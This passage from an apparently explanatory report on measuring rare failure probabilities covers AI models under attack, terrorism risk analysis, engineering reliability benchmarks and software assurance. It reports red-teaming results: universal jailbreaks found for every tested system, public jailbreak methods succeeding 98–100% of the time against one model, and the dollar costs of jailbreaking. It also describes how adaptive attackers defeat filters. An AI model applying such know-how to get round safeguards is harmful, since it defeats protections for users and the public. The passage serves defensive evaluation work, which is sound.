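Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers send as many queries as other users, so η = 10⁻⁴. If 10% of their attempts succeed, they add 10⁻⁵ to the overall failure rate. If p_ord is 10⁻⁷, that is a hundred times what ordinary users add. At a billion queries a day, attackers cause 10,000 failures and ordinary users cause 100. A developer who made ordinary users' failures ten times rarer would reduce the total by less than 1%.

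The methods in the earlier sections can estimate p_ord but not η or p_att, because η depends on how many people want to misuse the system and p_att depends on which attack methods they know. Wang and colleagues assumed a value for η. A tester can measure how often one attack procedure succeeds, but this equals p_att only if real attackers use the same procedure.

Both numbers can change overnight if someone shares a method that works. The values in this table are invented.

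| Situation | η | p_att | Overall failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone shares a method | 10⁻⁴ | 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| After someone publishes an easy method | 10⁻³ | 90% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| After the developer blocks that method | 10⁻³ | 2% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The failure probability rises 90-fold between the first two rows, although the model is the same.

*Security Stress Test*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One successful method was already public and had been written for the model's predecessor. Testing only direct requests would not have revealed this weakness.

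Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. A developer that has released a model's weights can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

### Repeated tries, directed search and adaptation

An attacker often needs only one success. If each of n independent tries succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻⁴, this is 9.5% after 1,000 tries, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. If the attacker keeps repeating one prompt x, p is q(x), the chance that an answer to that prompt fails. Using the average of q over all prompts instead would overstate a typical attacker's chance of success, because a few prompts may fail often and the rest almost never.

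The formula for independent tries no longer applies when the attacker learns from each try. Suppose the 12-letter string is a password, and after each guess the system reveals how many letters are in the right place. The attacker can then find the letters one at a time, in at most 26 × 12 = 312 guesses. The formula would give a chance of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ of finding the password in 312 guesses. Graded feedback helps the attacker for the same reason that it helps subset simulation.

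Even a crude search can make failures much easier to find. In Angell and colleagues' Phi-4 example, the worst of 25 rewordings raised the estimated failure probability from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19. If those estimates are right, someone who repeated the original wording would need about 3.2 million tries for a 95% chance of causing a failure. Someone who tried each rewording 20 times, 500 tries in all, would have at least a 98% chance.

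After release, attackers also respond to what the developer does. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, says attackers and defenders evolve together, and attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). A filter that stops 99% of last month's attacks therefore cuts the number of successes 100-fold only if attackers keep using last month's methods.

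### The dispute over terrorism risk

Security analysts had already argued about whether anyone can usefully assign probabilities to an attacker's choices. Probabilistic risk analysis, which grew out of work on reactor accidents and other engineered systems, can express terrorism risk as

risk = (probability of an attack) × (probability that it succeeds) × (consequences if it does).

In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended this approach. They acknowledged that terrorists, unlike nature, may adapt to defences, and introduced game theory as a further tool. But they considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of the risk, and argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows. On this view, uncertainty about an attacker's plans is the same kind of uncertainty as that about a beam's strength. This is close to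 the view of the JCSS, which interprets failure probabilities as degrees of belief.

A government with a limited budget has to decide which targets to protect, and any decision implies some judgement about which attacks are more likely. Writing down the probabilities at least lets other people challenge them.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that attackers can respond to the analysis. If they avoid the attacks that the defender ranks as most likely, their response makes the ranking wrong. If they instead choose the attacks that the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, even a random ranking would turn out to be correct.

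Keeping the analysis secret would prevent this, but Brown and Cox's main example doesn't depend on the attacker seeing the analysis. An attacker has two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. Without further protection, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. On these numbers alone, the attacker should choose B and the defender should protect against B. But the attacker might first do research that reveals whether a plan will work. The table gives the expected deaths in each case, calculated from their assumptions.

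| Defence | No useful research | Research reveals whether B will work | Research reveals whether A and B will work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |
| Protect against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |

The last column assumes that the attacker chooses A if both plans will work. Brown and Cox recommend the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest, which here means protecting against both plans. By their own numbers, a successful attack happens 72% of the time when the attacker can research both plans, compared with 60% when no research is possible. They nevertheless say that the defender is safest when the attacker can research both, because the attacker then gives up 28% of the time.

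Another of their examples shows why past success rates can be a poor guide to where defences are needed. In their invented data, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%. A's overall rate was higher because elite attackers mostly used A, while ordinary attackers mostly used B. Both groups succeeded more often with B than with A. The rate was 91% rather than 50% for elite attackers, and 10% rather than 5% for ordinary attackers. If stronger defences against A drove everyone to B, and these rates held, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. The 91% comes from only 11 attacks, so a real analyst would have to treat it cautiously. The same problem can arise when a developer blocks the attack method that currently succeeds most often without knowing what its users will try next.

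The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), published a year before Brown and Cox's paper, accepted threat, vulnerability and consequences as a reasonable way to break down risk. But it rejected multiplying the three to calculate terrorism risk, where they can't be treated as independent.

Brown and Cox show that a fixed attack probability can lead to a bad decision, but their example doesn't rule out using probabilities. If the defender knows that one of the first two columns applies, protecting against both plans is better when the chance that the attacker can research B is above 62.5%, and protecting against B is better otherwise. The mistake was leaving the attacker's research out of the model, and Brown and Cox agree that an analyst can include it.

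### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis keeps the probabilities but derives them from a model of how the attacker decides. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, illustrate it with a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. On the government's utility scale, the outcomes have these values:

- with marshals, 80 if there is no successful hijacking and 0 if there is one
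- without marshals, 100 if there is no successful hijacking and 10 if there is one.

An attempted hijacking succeeds 10% of the time with marshals and 80% without them. If π is the probability of an attempt, the expected utility is 80 − 8π with marshals and 100 − 72π without. The marshals are therefore worthwhile if π is above 31%.

To estimate π, the government describes its uncertainty about the attacker's aims and beliefs with probability distributions. A program draws one set of values, works out what an attacker with those values would do, and repeats this many times. In one draw, the attacker might value a successful hijacking at 90 and doing nothing at 20, expect to succeed 20% of the time with marshals and 70% without, and think there is a 50% chance that marshals are present. This attacker sees a 45% chance of success overall, so an attempt is worth 0.45 × 90 = 40.5. That is more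 than 20, so the attacker goes ahead. The share of draws that end in an attempt is the estimate of π. Rios and Rios Insua use two classes of attacker, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, because the government knows less about the second class. A rough estimate may be enough because the decision depends only on whether π is above 31%.

Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, call the probability of each attack the hardest input to obtain. The defender may not know what kind of reasoning the attacker uses. The attacker may also think about what the defender expects, the defender may try to account for that, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua stop this regress where the available information runs out, use a deliberately vague distribution at that level, and check whether that choice affects the answer. Banks and colleagues add that people rarely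 reason more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess.

This answers much of Brown and Cox's criticism, but the model still covers only attacks that the defender has thought of. That is a serious gap for language models, because a new kind of attack can succeed far more often than any on the developer's list. Developers probably have one advantage over counterterrorism analysts, since they can observe many more attempts.

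### Worst cases, effort and stated attackers

A developer who can't estimate the overall failure probability can still measure other things, such as the worst case over a permitted set of inputs. If a program proves that a classifier correctly labels every picture within distance 0.5 of a given picture, no attacker limited to such changes can succeed, and the developer doesn't need to know η. But the proof does not cover an attacker who rotates the picture, because rotation usually changes the pixels by much more than 0.5.

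Such proofs are also hard to obtain. Webb and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-hard, so it probably can't be made practical for every large network. Faster methods can certify some pictures but not others that are equally safe. Estimating the distance to the nearest failure without a proof is riskier. Webb and colleagues describe one method whose supposed lower limit on this distance was often larger than the distance to a failure already found.

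The permitted inputs to a language model include almost any text. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute's testers found a "universal jailbreak" for every system they tested. A universal jailbreak gets a model to comply with many kinds of request that it should refuse. A worst-case measure would therefore give all these systems the same result. Banks and colleagues object more generally that planning for the worst leads to expensive defences against opponents who are often less ruthless or calculating than the analysis assumes.

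The effort needed to find a failure does distinguish these systems. The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for the other. But the expert used a publicly known weakness on the first model and had to invent a method for the second, so part of the difference reflects what was already public. Once the second method is published, other attackers won't need seven hours.

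The effort also varied widely between kinds of request and between developers, and the institute found little relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. An evaluator therefore has to test each model on each kind of request. The institute also warns that compliance may not indicate real risk, because its measure doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

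Cost in dollars is another measure of effort. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, also from FAR.AI, reported tests of four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant*, notes to a podcast interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, the tests used about 1,500 attacks, made by combining mostly public methods. They deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's refusals.

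A successful attack for $300 proves that $300 is enough, though a better attacker might need less. An attacker might also succeed for less than $14,000 where a search costing that much found nothing. If the 1,500 attacks were random draws from all the possible combinations, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of combinations work. But an expert chose some of them, and an adaptive attacker wouldn't draw at random either.

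The third quantity is the failure probability for a specified attacker. A tester might specify an attacker who has a certain set of methods, makes 100 attempts and adjusts each one according to a fixed rule. If the rule and the model's answers both involve chance, the attacker's success probability is well defined, even though the attempts depend on each other. The tester can estimate this probability by running the whole attack many times and counting the successes, or by using splitting or importance sampling if success is rare.

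The result applies only to that attacker. It is most useful if the tester reports separate results for several kinds of attacker and lets readers supply their own estimates of how common each kind is. For example, if an attack succeeds in 20% of runs, readers who expect 1 to 100 such attacks per million users would estimate 0.2 to 20 successes per million users. This range doesn't include attackers whose methods the tester hasn't described.

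### Uses that remain

Estimates of accidental failure are still valid for users who aren't looking for failures, if the tester can separate these users from attackers. Logs of real use contain both groups. In the first row of the earlier table, attackers cause 99% of the failures, so a tester who sampled from the full log would estimate a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵ and could easily mistake it for the accidental rate, which is 10⁻⁷.

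A tester can also compare two versions of a system by running the same attacks on both. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacks, 40 succeed against both versions, 40 succeed only against the old one and 10 only against the new one. The success rate has fallen from 8% to 5%. Because the tester used the same attacks on both versions, the standard error of the difference is 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.1 if each version had been tested on its own random sample.

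This comparison can be misleading if the developer trained the new version on those same attacks. The new version may have learned to refuse those prompts while remaining just as vulnerable to others. A fairer test runs the same search procedure from scratch on each version, with the same budget. Even this test can only show improvement against that kind of search.

Samplers are also useful for finding failures to fix. Webb and colleagues' splitting method produces failing inputs along with its estimate, and they suggest using these inputs in training. Finding failures this way doesn't require accurate importance weights or a realistic input distribution, because each failure is real however the sampler reached it. A sampler faithful to ordinary use mostly finds the failures that users are most likely to meet, but an attacker may prefer a much rarer one that does more damage. Webb and colleagues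 point out that the input distribution can give more weight to the more damaging failures. The resulting estimate is no longer the probability of failure in ordinary use, but it can help the developer decide what to fix first.

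## Checking an estimate of an event too rare to observe

Suppose a tester has chosen an input distribution, excluded attackers from the analysis and estimated a failure probability of 10⁻⁷. Confirming this estimate to within 10% by plain Monte Carlo would take about a billion runs. Testers use other methods when that many runs are impractical, so the available checks are indirect, and each can miss some kinds of error.

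### Comparison with plain Monte Carlo

Testers usually check the method on an easier version of the problem. They loosen the definition of failure or increase the noise until failures are common enough to count, then compare the method's estimate with one from plain Monte Carlo. Most of the neural network studies described so far rely on some version of this check.

A method can pass a comparison at a probability of 10⁻² and still be badly wrong at 10⁻⁵. In Breitung's two-input example, a method that never samples the main failure region would be only 1% too low in the easier comparison, an error too small to notice, but its final estimate would be about 110 times too low. The tester therefore needs a separate reason to believe that no new kind of failure dominates at probabilities lower than those compared.

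Plain sampling at the real setting is also worth doing, even if it can't measure p. If an estimate of 10⁻⁷ is correct, 100,000 runs have only a 1% chance of containing a failure, so a single failure would be strong evidence that the estimate is too low. Three million runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the true probability is at most ten times the estimate. Showing that the estimate is too high would take tens of millions of runs.

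### Repeated runs and effective sample size

Repeating the whole calculation with new random numbers shows how much the estimate varies. On Breitung's example, a few repeats of subset simulation would often reveal the problem, because runs that find the main failure region give much higher estimates than runs that miss it.

When one estimate is high and several are low, the median usually comes from a run that missed the failure region, so reporting it or dropping the high estimate as an outlier can understate the probability of failure. Repeating the runs also can't reveal an error they all share, such as a wrong input distribution or a proposal centred on the wrong failure.

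For importance sampling, a single run also provides a warning sign. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where the sums run over the samples that failed. A hundred failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one failure has a weight of 1 and the other 99 have weights of 0.001, it is only 1.2, because the estimate depends almost entirely on one sample. For the earlier proposal centred on a design point at β = 4, a run of 450 samples has about 225 failures and an effective sample size of about 82. The tester should leave out the safe samples, whose weights can be enormous without affecting the estimate.

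A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. The formula uses only the samples drawn, so if the proposal distribution misses a failure region, the formula leaves out the huge weights that samples from that region would have had.

The fact that an estimate has stopped changing is also weak evidence that it is correct. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, tested 39 combinations of methods on 20 engineering problems. Many of these methods replace g with a surrogate, a fast approximation that the program refines as it runs. They found that rules that stop the run once the result looks stable tend to stop it too early.

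### Different methods and planted failures

Agreement between two methods is more convincing if they have different weaknesses. Helal and Elvira's comparison notes that FORM and SORM perform poorly on strongly nonlinear boundaries, surrogates add modelling error, and sampling methods can leave failure regions unexplored. FORM and subset simulation make a useful pair because the change of units that distorted subset simulation's estimate has no effect on FORM, and subset simulation can handle curvature that ruins FORM's estimate.

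Agreement between methods means less when they share a source of error. FORM and SORM agreed on the network with creases, and both were too low by a factor of about 17,000. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling and Pernice and Aranguri's extrapolation both rely on an altered model to produce failures, so both can miss failures that the altered model seldom produces. Two importance samplers can also agree because each returns zero, as often happened in Parulekar and Liu's tests. Methods that use the same input distribution and the same judge will share any errors in either.

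A tester can also plant a failure of known probability and see whether the method finds it. For an image classifier under Gaussian noise, the tester can choose a random direction and count as a failure any noisy image more than 5.2 standard deviations from the original in that direction. These failures have a probability of Φ(−5.2), or about 10⁻⁷. For a language model with a fixed prompt, the tester can pick a harmless sentence and multiply its token probabilities to get the exact probability that the answer begins with it. If that probability is about 10⁻⁷, the tester can count answers that begin with the sentence as failures and compare the method's estimate with the exact value.

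Testing a method on planted failures catches many errors that the other checks miss, because the right answer is known in advance. But these tests measure only how well the method handles failures like the planted ones. If it finds 18 of 20, the tester can be 95% confident that the method would find at least 72% of failures of the same kind. Real failures may be harder to find. For example, a harmful answer can take millions of forms, and a method that is good at finding one particular sentence might find only a few of them.

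### Engineering benchmarks

Engineers have also compared their methods on shared problems. Schuëller and Pradlwarter's *Benchmark study on reliability estimation in higher dimensions of structural systems* (2007) collected several research groups' solutions to problems with many inputs, including structures that vibrate under random forces. It compared the methods' accuracy and the number of runs they needed.

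Rózsás and Slobbe of the Dutch research organisation TNO ran a stricter test, the Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019. According to its *Introduction*, earlier comparisons disclosed only final results and let analysts explore the problems in unrealistic ways. They hid g on a server, where entrants submitted input values and received only the corresponding values of g. Nine groups took part, and the challenge had 16 problems with one limit-state function and 11 with several.

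The Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019's *Results* plots the anonymous answers as reliability indices but gives no summary number for how much they differed. Such plots can make large disagreements look small, because near β = 5 a difference of 0.5 in the index is a factor of 12 in the failure probability.

Moustapha and colleagues report that their own entry was the most accurate and the most efficient on 24 of the 27 problems. It fitted a surrogate to g, then ran subset simulation on the surrogate with 100,000 samples per level, which is practical because the surrogate is fast to evaluate. In their separate tests, no combination of methods was best on every problem. When a combination failed, the surrogate was never the main cause. For example, importance sampling still performed poorly on problems with several failure regions.

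These results are encouraging for problems of this size, but 11 of the 20 problems in the separate tests came from the challenge, so the two sets of results are not independent evidence. The tests also had at most 100 inputs, far fewer than even a small image has.

The reference answers also needed checking. *Reliability problems*, from the structural reliability benchmarking framework, gives the challenge's formulas and failure probabilities and says other accurate calculations should differ only slightly. Moustapha and colleagues list their own reference values for some of the same problems. The last column comes from numerically integrating the published formulas.

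| Problem | Inputs | Organisers' value | Moustapha and colleagues' value | Numerical integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP14 | 5 | 7.52 × 10⁻³ | 7.69 × 10⁻⁴ | about 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| RP28 | 2 | 1.46 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.31 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1.45 × 10⁻⁷ |
| RP31 | 2 | 1.80 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.20 × 10⁻³ | about 3.2 × 10⁻³ |

The organisers' values for the formulas as printed are about ten times too high for RP14 and 18 times too low for RP31. Misprints may explain both discrepancies. Ten thousand plain samples would have exposed either discrepancy. For RP31, they should produce about 32 failures, while the published value implies about two. The same mistake would be much harder to notice in a problem with a true probability of 10⁻⁷.

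### When the judge is wrong

None of these checks test whether the definition of failure is correct, and for a language model that definition is usually a judge's verdict. Angell and colleagues, for example, estimate the probability that their judge gives a high score, which equals the probability of harm only if the judge is right.

Suppose the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶ and the judge flags every failure, along with one in 10,000 harmless outputs. The probability of a flag is then about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, and about 99% of flagged outputs are false alarms. Even an exact estimate of the flag rate would overstate the failure probability about 100-fold.

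Better sampling doesn't help, because the ideal proposal is the true distribution restricted to flagged outputs, and 99% of its samples are also false alarms. A real sampler that follows the judge's score may do worse. If the judge's mistakes are easier to reach than real failures, it will collect mostly mistakes and may miss the real failures altogether.

Human reviewers can correct the estimate. The tester draws flagged outputs at random, with probability proportional to their importance weights, and asks reviewers which are real failures. The share that are real estimates the judge's precision, and multiplying the flag rate by this precision gives the corrected estimate. An unweighted sample would measure precision under the proposal distribution, where the mix of real failures and false flags may be very different.

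If a fraction π of flagged outputs are real failures and reviewers check m independently drawn flagged outputs, the coefficient of variation of the estimated precision is √((1 − π)/(mπ)). With π = 1%, reducing this error to 10% takes 9,900 reviews, or about 500 hours at three minutes each. An error of 30% takes 1,100 reviews, or 55 hours. Importance sampling reduces the number of model runs but not the number of reviews. Plain Monte Carlo would need about as many reviews for a 10% error, because 10⁸ runs would produce about 10,000 flagged outputs, of which 100 would be real failures.

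A stricter second judge can reduce the number of reviews needed by rechecking the flagged outputs. If it keeps every real failure and removes 99% of the false alarms, the precision rises to about 50%, and 100 reviews are enough for a 10% error. This works only if the second judge doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, and two language models with similar training may well make the same mistakes.

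Reviewing flagged outputs also can't find failures that the judge missed. If the judge misses half of all failures, the corrected estimate is half the true value. Unflagged outputs would then contain one real failure in two million, so reviewing them at random is impractical. The tester can instead plant known failures of many kinds and measure how many the judge flags, although this again covers only the kinds that the tester thought of.

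### Calculated probabilities and recorded collapses

Structural engineers can compare their calculations with a long record of failures. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reviews 216 publications and reports that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error. Love et al. (2011) give 80% to 90%, citing a 1976 study by Matousek and Schneider. Typical errors include a wrong load in the design or a missing reinforcing bar. Ordinary reliability calculations and the safety factors in design codes do not account for these errors.

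If 90% of failures come from causes outside the calculation, and the calculation is right about the rest, the total failure probability is ten times the calculated one. For an office building that only just meets the Eurocode's one-year target, the total would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year instead of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. If 60% of failures came from outside causes, the total would be 2.5 times the calculated value.

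These multipliers are rough. Ren and colleagues criticise investigators for stopping once they find someone to blame, without asking what conditions led to the mistake, so the label "human error" covers many different causes. A stronger design can survive some errors, but it does not make them less common. If errors cause collapses at a rate of 10⁻⁵ a year regardless of the design, cutting the calculated annual probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ reduces the total by only 8%.

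Some researchers have tried to include human error in the calculation. Ren and colleagues describe a survey by Stewart that found an average error rate of 0.0163 for small design tasks, such as looking up a value in a table. At that rate, a design with 100 independent tasks has an 81% chance of at least one error before anyone checks it. In a simulation by De Haan, adding normal supervision to the designer's own checks cut the failure probability by a factor of about 2.4.

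An estimate for a machine learning system leaves out similar causes. An engineer may deploy the wrong version of a model, connect it to a tool with too many permissions, or switch off a filter during maintenance and forget to turn it back on. Suppose a service has a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per query with its filter on and 1% with it off. If the filter is off for one hour a year, that hour adds about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to the average failure probability, eleven times the probability with the filter on. The 10⁻⁷ estimate may be correct, but it applies only when everything around the model works as intended. Using it as the total risk requires separate evidence about the rest of the system.

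### The limits of assurance from testing

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1990s, when aircraft began to depend on computers. A critical aircraft system must usually have a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems*, asked what failure-free operation can show. If an observer starts with almost no knowledge of the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is roughly

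t/(t + s).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has only an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours. A much stronger claim has to come mostly from the prior, as in the HIP-LLM example. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, including past experience with similar systems and the quality of the development process, and concluded that it could not support such extreme claims either.

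*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that assuming independent failures does not remove the need for extensive testing. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, and a test shows that each version fails on one input in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both versions fail together with probability 10⁻⁸, which the tester can calculate without observing a joint failure. But checking for independence requires measuring the rate of joint failures, which takes as much testing as the calculation was supposed to save. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

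The limit is less severe for some machine learning systems, because many copies of a model can run in parallel. Showing that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁷ per query takes 30 million failure-free trials. At one cent per trial, including the cost of judging the output, that would cost $300,000, which a large developer could afford. Running that many trials is far less practical for an agent whose tasks each take a day.

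Rare-event methods rely on assumptions to use fewer runs than the rule of three requires. Subset simulation can estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶ from 5,500 runs, while 5,500 plain runs without a failure would only show that the probability is below about 5 × 10⁻⁴. Subset simulation assumes that the samples at each level represent the whole region below the threshold, including any part that leads to most of the failures. It doesn't assume that the levels are independent, because it multiplies conditional probabilities, whose product is exactly the failure probability.

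Doubt about such an assumption can easily outweigh the estimate. Suppose a method gives 10⁻⁷, but there is a 5% chance that its assumptions fail, in which case the true failure probability is 10⁻⁴. The average over both possibilities is

0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶,

which is 50 times the estimate. For the doubt to add no more than 10⁻⁷, the chance that the assumptions fail would have to be at most one in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing this from the method's track record would take about 3,000 successes without an error on comparable problems. The TNO challenge had 27 problems, and even a perfect score on all of them would leave an upper bound of about 11%.

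A proof can sometimes replace the track record. When a network is small enough for Bai and colleagues' program to list every dominating point, the tester knows that the proposal has not missed a failure region. The tester still needs evidence that the noise follows the assumed distribution and that the labels are right.
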